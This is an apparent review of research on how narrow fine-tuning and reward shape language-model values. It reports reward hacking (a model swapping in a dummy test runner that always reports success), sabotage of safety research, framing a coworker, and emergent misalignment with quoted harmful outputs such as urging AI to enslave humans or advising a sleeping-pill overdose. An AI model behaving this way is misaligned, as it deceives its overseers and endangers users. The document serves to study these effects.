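Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in many other situations. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in *Nature* that January. It also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, the trained model proposed that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent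 misalignment*.

A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before would have fitted the 6,000 examples equally well. The training was supervised and used example answers instead of a reward. Like the reward in other cases, the examples specified only part of the model's behavior. They showed the model how to answer a programming request but not what to say to someone who is bored.

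### The same code with a different request

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describe several variations that help to locate the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Misalignment on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Yes |
| Secure code for the same requests | None |
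| Insecure code that users request for educational purposes | None |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger appears |
| Insecure code, but only 500 different examples | Little |
| Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | Yes |

The third row is the most informative because the model's answers were the same as in the first. Only the user's request differed, making the insecure code look like help instead of sabotage. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such an answer.

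The training also did more than remove a safeguard. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with a jailbroken model, which had been trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, yet gave more malicious answers to innocent questions.

The effect of the request may not hold for every model. Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on unexplained insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no explanation, but this difference didn't show up in what the model later wrote.

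After training on the original examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer misaligned answers than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code.

### Characters that the model already knows

One explanation is that a model learns to write like many kinds of people during pretraining, because the text comes from many kinds of authors. Someone who hands over unsafe code without a warning is more likely than most to be malicious, so training a model to do this would strengthen a malicious character and affect its answers on every subject. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation by identifying a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so.

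In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models. When they strengthened a single pattern in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the texts most closely connected to these patterns and found many stories about villains and domination. Pretraining text is therefore a plausible source of these patterns, but they did not pretrain a model without such stories to see whether the effect disappeared.

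Nadaf tested whether the internal structure involved in this broad change exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that represent the speaker's character. Removing these directions throughout a later fine-tuning run on bad examples reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

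But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn one without the other. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they may not come from pretraining.

### Predicting which questions go wrong

Training might also favour the broad change because it is easier to learn, which would be a kind of simplicity bias. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues in which a model reached the general solution much more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues then tried to steer training towards a better-behaved solution by changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the training steps are at each point in a run.

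Researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using several training schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one that had learned the advice better, judged by training loss, also behaved better on other subjects. The largest advantage in behavior was about 17 points out of 100 on a test of 24 questions, but only 1.5 to 4 points on tests of 200 or more, so most of the apparent advantage was probably noise. Runs that learned the bad advice more thoroughly generally behaved worse on other subjects.

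Schedules change the learning rule only mildly, and Zhang and colleagues tried them on one model and one set of examples. A different optimizer might still lead to a different solution, as it did for the networks that could identify digits by either the handwriting or a bright pixel.

The starting model was more informative. Before the fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity as it read each test question. A simple statistical method used these recordings to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the model's answers were after fine-tuning. Recordings from the pretrained-only version worked about as well.

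Each calculation used a single fine-tuned model, so the questions varied but the starting model and the training examples did not. The result therefore means that the way a model represents a question before fine-tuning partly determines how far the bad advice will spread to it. It does not measure the starting model's share of the misalignment, just as heritability does not measure the share of a trait that is due to genes. The unexplained variation could come from the examples, from errors in scoring, or from information in the recordings that the method missed.

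The examples clearly matter too, because fine-tuning the same model on different subjects led it to give misaligned answers to different questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some.

### The same conversations with a different reward

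In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They used reinforcement learning, so the training signal was an actual reward. They generated conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a blogger asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier is real, and an answer that plainly retracts the claim earns a higher reward.

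These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary training run. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model trained for the same amount on ordinary data alone. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model was significantly worse on three.

In a stricter test, the special conversations were all about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations about other subjects. On programming tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On a test of general misalignment, its score rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, which could easily be chance.

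Jagadeesh and colleagues then kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original reward had significantly improved results on seven. Since both runs used the same situations, the difference came from what was rewarded. The main reservation is that the reported error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs.

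The reward can't be the whole explanation, because the special rewards in the health experiment never concerned programming. The training must have affected programming through something the model already treated as common to both subjects, perhaps honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues consider this likely, and accept that their evaluations may resemble the training conversations more than they appear to.

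The new model did better than the ordinary one on 19 of 20 evaluations even when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered. This comparison leaves out refusals, which could by themselves raise a more cautious model's score. The new model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary one.

Finally, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08 for a model that had been through the beneficial training and by 0.36 for one that had not yet been through any reinforcement learning. This comparison is less useful than the others because ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

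### When cheating spreads and when it doesn't

If rewarding honesty in health conversations improves a model generally, we might expect rewarding cheating to make it worse generally. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack (cheat) on its own programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

In contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) found little broader misalignment in two open models that learned to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of programming tasks with exploitable scoring, and both models came to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and on one set of tasks it replaced the test runner with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, mostly ones similar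 to those in training. But they gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions only about 1% of the time, and six tests from the Anthropic study showed no increase in misalignment.

Two other groups obtained results between these extremes. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's study at the UK AI Security Institute. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that only cheating could pass them. The four studies differ in several ways at once:

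| Starting model | How the model learned about the hacks | Training tasks | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | Training documents or hints in the prompt | Anthropic's real programming tasks | Strong |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes each | Documents, hints or both | Contest problems with three hacks | Inconsistent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, with added documents in some runs | Problems with wrong tests | Clear |
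| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | By trying them in training | Many tasks and hacks | None found |

How often a model misbehaves can vary widely between tests. One of Golechha and colleagues' Olmo models framed a coworker for a violation 65% of the time in a test where doing so could gain it influence, but it gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions.

The starting model probably explains part of the disagreement. GPT-OSS 120b appears in two of the studies, and Golechha and colleagues also found hardly any increase in its misalignment when it learned to cheat from hints in the prompt. But Yudelson and Ivanov made both of their models, including GPT-OSS 120b, broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad examples. Unlike such fine-tuning, reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model itself produces, so rewarding cheating might strengthen malice only in a model whose cheating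 is already malicious.

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest other reasons. A model that repeats the same three hacks may come to act as a cheater in general, while one that needs many different hacks may learn a collection of tricks. Documents about reward hacking may teach a model to see it as a single bad trait, but they can't be essential, because Anthropic's models became misaligned with hints alone. The training may also have been too short or badly tuned. A commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment this way failed and went unpublished, which would make the effect look more reliable than it is.

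Jose and Stastny's experiments separate these causes better because they changed one thing at a time. When the training prompt described reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this case, the Llama model still learned to cheat but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to. This resembles Betley's educational request, which also changed what the same behaviour implied.

They then kept the prompt the same and changed the starting model. They first trained one version on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge an action by its results. After the same reinforcement learning, this version gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, while the ordinary Llama model hardly changed. Both models were rewarded for passing tests, so the difference in their ethical answers came from what they had learned beforehand.

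Another version was trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. It defended this view even in debate, yet after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than the ordinary model. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs of the ordinary model. Jose and Stastny had hoped the documents would break the association between cheating and misconduct, but they suspect the documents strengthened it. A developer can therefore change what a model says about a behaviour without controlling what the model learns from being rewarded for it.

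### Is broad misalignment one thing?

Most of these studies rely on another language model as a judge. In Betley's method, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers in several ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. The treatment of threshold scores matters because judges give some scores more often than others. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one of them.

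The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but about 6% on a larger set of 48. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A rate of around 5% may therefore show only that unusual training has weakened some of a model's earlier good behaviour. This objection is weaker for the original GPT-4o result, because training GPT-4o on secure code caused no misalignment.

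Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning. If r is how often the original model shows a behaviour and r′ how often the fine-tuned one does, the change is

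$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour. Small rises can look large when a behaviour is already common. For a model that already deceived 60% of the time before the training, a Δ of 0.425 is a rise of 17 percentage points.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The rate on Betley's eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change across the behaviours, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original dataset, gave an average rate of zero on Betley's questions but increased discrimination by 0.18.

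"Broad misalignment" is therefore a loose name for several changes that often occur together. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared OpenAI's models on many alignment evaluations. Models that did well on one evaluation tended to do well on others, but the average correlation was only 0.11.

In the benchmark, all eight starting models had the same training examples and settings, so they can be compared directly. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of Ministral's change may reflect lost ability, because it also became about 7 points worse at ordinary tasks. Each combination had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

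The lowest figure may reflect the model's architecture more than its values. Domingues and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. Qwen3.8 27B has an unusual design, and those weights didn't reach the mechanism that 48 of its 64 layers use to combine information from different words. The model might be harder to corrupt, or it might only appear so because the method could change less of it.

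## What the cases share and how the contributions can be measured

The nine cases differ widely in how much the experimenters held fixed, so they also differ in what they can show about where a value comes from.

| Case | Held fixed | Varied | Source of bias tested | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Cues | Illness or shock | Inborn links between cue and outcome | A value (lasting avoidance) |
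| Monkeys and fruit flies | Monkeys: the filmed panic. Flies: the final test | Monkeys: the feared object. Flies: which cue was reliable for their ancestors | Evolved readiness to learn | Monkeys: fear, over a few days. Flies: learning |
| Human values | Twins' age and usually their home | Proportion of shared genes | All inherited differences at once | Values and other traits |
| Maze agents | Network and learning rule | Sequence of goals or, in other studies, the seed | Salience of colours and shapes | A value, but only in mazes |
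| Random rewards and optimizers | Usually the starting model and data | Reward, clipping or optimizer | Starting point and learning rule | Skills and habits |
| Reward models | Comparisons and settings | Base model | Starting point | Leanings in scores |
| Hitchhiking traits | Base model and learning rule | Accuracy of hints, and seed | Traits that accompany reward at the start | Behaviour |
| Reward-seeking | The training run | Beliefs about the grader, and amount of training | Effect of longer reward training | A motive, mainly in programming |
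| Narrow training | Usually the starting model | Examples, reward or earlier documents | Associations the model already has | Conduct across many subjects |

Most of these experiments changed only the learner or only the reward, which helps explain why some studies emphasise the learner and others the reward. An experiment that changes only one of them cannot show which matters more.

The studies with the best experimental control are rarely the ones that best measure values. Researchers have cleanly isolated the optimizer's effect in digit-recognition networks, but these networks don't pursue goals. Twin studies measure real values but can't isolate a single inherited cause. The maze experiments come closest to doing both, though the agents' values concern only a few coloured shapes.

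### Crossing learners with rewards

In a crossed design, researchers train each learner under every reward and repeat each combination with several random seeds. Suppose learners A and B each train under two rewards. The score is how many times the trained agent chooses a red object in 100 new situations.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Learner B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
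| Average | 65 | 45 | 55 |

Each score is the sum of four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

The overall average μ is 55. The learner effect a is +5 for A and −5 for B, and the reward effect b is +10 for reward 1 and −10 for reward 2. If these effects simply added up, learner A would score 55 + 5 + 10 = 70 under reward 1. It actually scores 80, so the remaining part c, called the interaction, is 10. The other three scores also differ by 10 from what the separate effects predict.

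Each effect's share of the variation is its square divided by the sum of the squares. The squares are 25 for the learner, 100 for the reward and 100 for the interaction, which add up to 225. The learner therefore accounts for 11% of the variation, and the reward and the interaction for 44% each, with rounding.

The interaction is a joint effect of the learner and the reward. Switching from reward 2 to reward 1 raises A's score by 40 points and leaves B's unchanged. We could say that A is sensitive to the reward or that the change of reward affects only A, and both statements describe the same four scores. The interaction would disappear if B were a copy of A or if the two rewards were identical.

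The shares also depend on which learners and rewards the researchers chose. With a different second reward, under which A scored 70 and B scored 40, the learner's share would rise from 11% to 90%, the reward's would fall to 10%, and the interaction would be zero. Adding a third learner that behaves exactly like B to the original experiment would change the shares to 14% for the learner, 29% for the reward and 57% for the interaction. Heritability has the same limitation. So does a figure from an earlier survey by Christian and colleagues, in which the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently ten reward models ranked words and other tokens. Those models were all built on Llama or Gemma, and a survey that included Qwen could have produced a different number.

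Running each combination with several seeds shows how much of an apparent interaction could be chance. If runs of the same combination typically vary by 10 points (one standard deviation), the estimated interaction of 10 has a standard error of 5 with one seed per combination and 2.2 with five. The typical variation also can't be estimated from a single run per combination.

However, changing the seed must actually change the training run. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that a fault in how the training software passed on the seed had made supposedly different runs identical. Anyone who trusted those runs would have concluded that chance had no effect.

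In a crossed experiment, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

To see which models resembled each other, the researchers grouped them by pretrained model, by instructions and at random, then calculated how well separated the groups were on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, by instructions 0.03, and at random 0.01. Models were therefore more alike when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instructions, although a score of 0.10 still means that the groups overlapped a great deal. The method doesn't estimate whether the effect of the instructions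 depends on the pretrained model. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the result can't establish that their pretraining text was responsible.

In another crossed experiment, later training mattered more than the base model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*) trained three base models on survey answers from two groups who disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied each group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% and used five sequences of training methods. On questions the training covered, the models usually favored the larger group's answers by more than that group's share of the data. The sequence of methods affected this exaggeration more than the base model did.

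The two experiments don't contradict each other. Liu and colleagues designed their data to shift the opinions they later measured, whereas Itzhak and colleagues used general instructions not meant to change cognitive biases. The studies also measured different outcomes, as one compared overall patterns of bias and the other compared how much models exaggerated an imbalance. Murthy and colleagues, and Domingues and colleagues, also crossed base models with training data, but neither group repeated its combinations with several seeds.

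### How readily a value forms and how long it lasts

A learner's contribution can also show in how quickly it learns. *Readiness* is the amount of training a learner needs to reach a fixed criterion, such as choosing the target in 90% of new mazes. Seligman's continuum ranks associations by this measure. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with β and λ both 1 and each cue trained alone, a light with a salience of 0.4 reaches a value of 0.9 in 5 trials, while a tone with a salience of 0.1 needs 22 trials.

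This measure can mislead in two ways. A learner that starts closer to the criterion will reach it sooner even if it learns no faster, so researchers need to record the starting level and the whole learning curve. Fast learning may also just reflect a salient cue, so researchers need a second outcome for comparison.

*Persistence* is how long a value lasts once the reward no longer supports it or starts to favour the opposite. In the example, if food stops and β stays the same, the light's value falls below 0.1 after 5 trials and the tone's after 22. The rule thus implies that values learned quickly are also lost quickly. Garcia's early observations suggest otherwise. According to American Scientist, the rats learned a lasting aversion to saccharin in a single pairing, but their avoidance of the radiation compartment took longer to form and was less stable. This was not a controlled comparison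 of how the two faded, but it is a good reason to measure readiness and persistence separately.

Liu and colleagues measured persistence by giving models a political preference and then trying to remove it. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on a different mixture of Democratic and Republican answers. The copies ranged from almost complete agreement with one party to almost complete agreement with the other. They then retrained every copy on each of the eleven mixtures.

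A second round of fine-tuning on example answers easily removed the first preference. Every copy became balanced with a new mixture of 40% to 60% Democratic answers. DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, preserved much more of the original preference. Balanced data left the copies close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. With some sequences that included the reinforcement learning method GRPO, no mixture could balance certain copies.

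Whether a value persists therefore depends on the learning rule used in later training as well as on the value itself. GRPO may have had trouble because it learns from differences in reward among a model's own answers. A strongly partisan model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the rewards differ little. Liu and colleagues offer this explanation for why GRPO exaggerates imbalances less, and it could apply here too.

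Models can also express similar preferences but differ in how easily those preferences are overridden. In one test, experimenters tried to override the answers of Republican-leaning models without changing the models' weights. The flip rate was 2% for models that had leaned Republican since the first stage and 10% for those that had started neutral. Some of this difference may come from how strongly each group leaned at the end, because the experimenters grouped models by a range of scores.

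Another measure is the amount of shared training data needed to close a gap between two learners, such as the roughly 100,000 comparisons that Christian and colleagues needed for Llama and Gemma. A useful definition of "closed" would be a gap no wider than the usual gap between two seeds of the same base model. Researchers also need to follow the gap during training, because it may level off before it closes, and extrapolating from its early decline would then wrongly predict that it closes.

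### Forecasting the result before training

If the learner's starting state shapes what it becomes, researchers should be able to predict some of the result. Reflection's growth equation and the saliency matrix of Brown and Young were attempts to do this. But a poor forecast is hard to interpret, because the forecaster may have missed something important or the result may have depended largely on chance.

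In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) developed a way to separate these possibilities. Duan compared 18 further-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models. Most of the versions came from different research groups and were trained with reinforcement learning. Each version attempted hundreds of competition mathematics problems, 64 times per problem. Duan focused on problems the base model solved less than 10% of the time and measured how much each version's success rate improved on them.

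If the improvements were mostly chance, separate runs would improve on different problems. Duan therefore split the runs into two halves, averaged the gains on each problem within each half, and calculated the correlation *r* between the two sets of averages. A standard formula then estimates the reliability *R* of the average over all the runs:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad \text{noise ceiling} = \sqrt{R}$$

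The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation that any forecast can be expected to have with the average gains. If *r* is 0.68, for example, *R* is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.9.

For independent runs, the ceilings were 0.89 and 0.90, so versions of the same base model tended to improve on the same problems. But on problems that both base models sometimes solved, their average gains correlated at only 0.25. The shared pattern therefore depended mainly on the combination of base model and problem. One of the runs Duan included came from Shao and colleagues' work on spurious rewards.

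The high ceilings apply to averages over many runs, so a forecaster could predict the average fairly well and still be wrong about a single run. For a single run, the shared pattern explained only 28% of the variation in gains for one base model and 36% for the other. Measurement noise accounted for 5% and 7%. The rest came from factors specific to the run, including its data, algorithm and seed.

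Duan then tested forecasts based on information available before training, such as how often the base model already solved a problem and the probability it assigned to a correct solution. The best forecast was the success rate of a larger model, whose correlation ρ with the average gains was 0.52 for one base model and 0.45 for the other. Duan calculated ρ²/*R* to find how much of the predictable variation the forecast captured. The result was 30% for the first model (0.27/0.90) and 24% for the second.

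The gains of another copy of the same base model gave a better forecast. They correlated with those of a new run at 0.52 and 0.34 on average, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. Some of this agreement arose because Duan subtracted the same estimate of the base model's success rate to calculate both copies' gains. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, which were still higher than those of the best single signals.

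These are gains in skill, and nobody has calculated a noise ceiling for values in this way. Researchers could replace the mathematics problems with several hundred situations that test honesty or deference to a user, then compare many trained versions of one base model. The shared pattern might be weaker for values, because developers agree on the correct answers to mathematics problems but reward different kinds of conduct.

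### A Garcia-style test for AI

Testing whether a learner links particular cues to particular outcomes requires a design like Garcia and Koelling's, with two cues and two outcomes. A crossed table of learners and rewards can't show this. In the mazes, one group of agents would earn a reward for reaching a red cross, and the other would lose points for touching it on the way to an exit. The experimenters would then test shape and colour separately.

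Matching the two cues' salience beforehand makes the result much easier to interpret. Suppose that nobody matched them, and shape had 90% of the influence in the rewarded group and 60% in the penalised group. This could be a selective association, or the penalised agents may simply have learned less about both features, which would make the gap between them look smaller. If the cues are equally salient to begin with, the explanations predict clearly different results:

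| Explanation | Group rewarded for reaching the object | Group penalised for touching it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience only | Shape and colour equal | Shape and colour equal |
| Reward stronger than penalty | Both strong | Both weak |
| Selective association | Mostly shape | Mostly colour |

The last row could also come out the other way round. What matters is that the stronger cue changes with the outcome.

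Pounds matched cues for pigeons before making the birds ill. To match cues in the mazes, experimenters could start with the feature strengths fitted by Brown and Young, since red's strength falls between those of the diamond and the ring. Those strengths come from agents rewarded for reaching an object, so experimenters would still need a separate task that uses neither of the main outcomes, such as one where the object indicates which of two doors is open. They could then enlarge or shrink the shape until new agents relied on shape and colour equally.

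The experiments on rats also suggest which controls to include. Every agent should experience the reward and the penalty equally often, with the red cross preceding only one of them. Domjan describes how the rats spent sessions in the chamber on three days between the punishments and the test, which removed any fear of the chamber itself. Testing agents in new mazes with different backgrounds would serve a similar purpose.

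Nausea and pain reach a rat's brain by different routes, but an ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives every outcome as a single number. The learning rule treats two penalties of −1 identically, even if the designer meant them to represent different things. The agent can therefore form a selective association only if the outcomes differ in some other way, such as their sign, what the agent observes, or the action that earns the reward.

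With a language model, the rewarded action is the easiest of these to vary. All the training questions could be about chemistry and typed without capital letters. One copy of the model would be rewarded for refusing to answer, and another for answering in a single sentence. Both would then be tested on chemistry questions with normal capitalisation and on uncapitalised questions about other subjects. If the first copy mainly refused the chemistry questions and the second mainly gave short answers to the uncapitalised ones, the model would have linked each cue more readily to one kind of response. Experimenters would again have to make sure first that the two cues were equally easy to learn, for instance by checking that the model learned equally fast from either one when choosing between two meaningless code words.

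No one appears to have published a test of this kind on an artificial learner, although researchers may have used the design under another name. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a related method, in which experimenters train a model on documents about a fictitious character with two behaviours, then fine-tune the model to show one of them. They measure whether the other behaviour appears too, and compare the result with a model that never saw the documents. This method creates a link between behaviours instead of testing for one that already exists. It could become a crossed experiment if one model were trained on documents that pair a behaviour with honesty, for example, and another on documents that pair the same behaviour with caution. Fine-tuning both models to show that behaviour should then make the first more honest and the second more cautious.

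### Separating architecture, pretraining data and learning rule

A crossed experiment that compares Llama with Qwen cannot separate the effects of architecture, pretraining text and learning rule. To separate them, researchers need models that differ in only one of the three.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two such collections to study social stereotypes. One had ten models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their pretraining seed, and the other had 25 models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text. The researchers measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matched sentence that contradicted the stereotype.

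Changing the seed barely affected the overall scores, which had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points on two benchmarks. But scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points between seeds. A stable overall score can therefore hide large random differences in a particular trait, so researchers need enough seeds to measure the variation in each trait they care about.

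The effects of the text were less clear. In one comparison, Yahia and colleagues mixed two large collections of text, raising the share of one from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points. The stereotype scores were 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. Each mixture had only one seed. If these models vary as much between seeds as the smaller ones did, two runs on the same mixture would often differ by more than a point, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

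A fuller experiment could train two architectures on each of two collections of text, using the same tokenizer and optimizer throughout. With five seeds for each combination, this would take 20 pretraining runs. Each pretrained model could then go through four separate reward stages, one for each combination of two learning rules and two rewards, for a total of 80 short runs. Reusing each pretrained model in this way would save compute, because pretraining takes more compute than a reward stage.

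Small and medium-sized models can be pretrained several times on different collections of text. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, and the 25 models with different texts had 1 billion each. Itzhak and colleagues call the approach "costly and unrealistic", which is too pessimistic for models of these sizes. For the largest models, repeating all of pretraining with several seeds is unlikely to be practical.

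Experiments on the later stages of training cost less. Højmark and colleagues varied a large model's beliefs during these stages, and Jagadeesh and colleagues varied the rewards. A leading laboratory could therefore vary beliefs, rewards and learning rules from a shared checkpoint, with a few seeds for the most important comparisons. It could also test checkpoints saved during a pretraining run it was already doing. These experiments would measure the effects of later training well but couldn't separate the effects of the architecture from those of the pretraining text.

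Stopping pretraining early might reduce the compute needed for that separation. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotyping in one 1-billion-parameter model rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining. If some values form equally early, researchers could compare many texts or architectures with a fraction of the usual compute. But models that have barely begun training often can't give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, so this approach would be better for measuring simple preferences between sentences than decisions in realistic situations.

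Small models allow many more repetitions. Li ran about 240 experiments in roughly 235 hours of computing time on a single advanced chip, or about an hour each. The study compared eight training algorithms on models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same model family and grade-school mathematics problems. SimPO came last among the main preference-learning methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 16 points below training on example answers, but came first on the 7-billion-parameter model, 9 points above training on example answers.

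Much of SimPO's lead in the larger model came from formatting. The strict scoring rejected answers in the wrong format. A more lenient method lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raised the score for training on example answers by 3.9, which left the two almost tied. Even so, SimPO looked clearly worse in the small model and no longer did in the larger one. The larger models also used low-rank adaptation, but a comparison at 3 billion parameters suggests that this didn't cause the change.

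Small models are therefore useful for checking whether an effect is possible, finding faults in an experiment and learning how many seeds it needs. They are much less reliable for predicting how large an effect will be in a leading model, or which of two learning rules will have more influence. Both the gap between freedom and love and the effect of training on insecure code varied with model size. Before applying a result to larger models, researchers should repeat the experiment at several sizes and check that the effect keeps the same direction. They could then use their few large-scale runs for the comparisons that pass this check.
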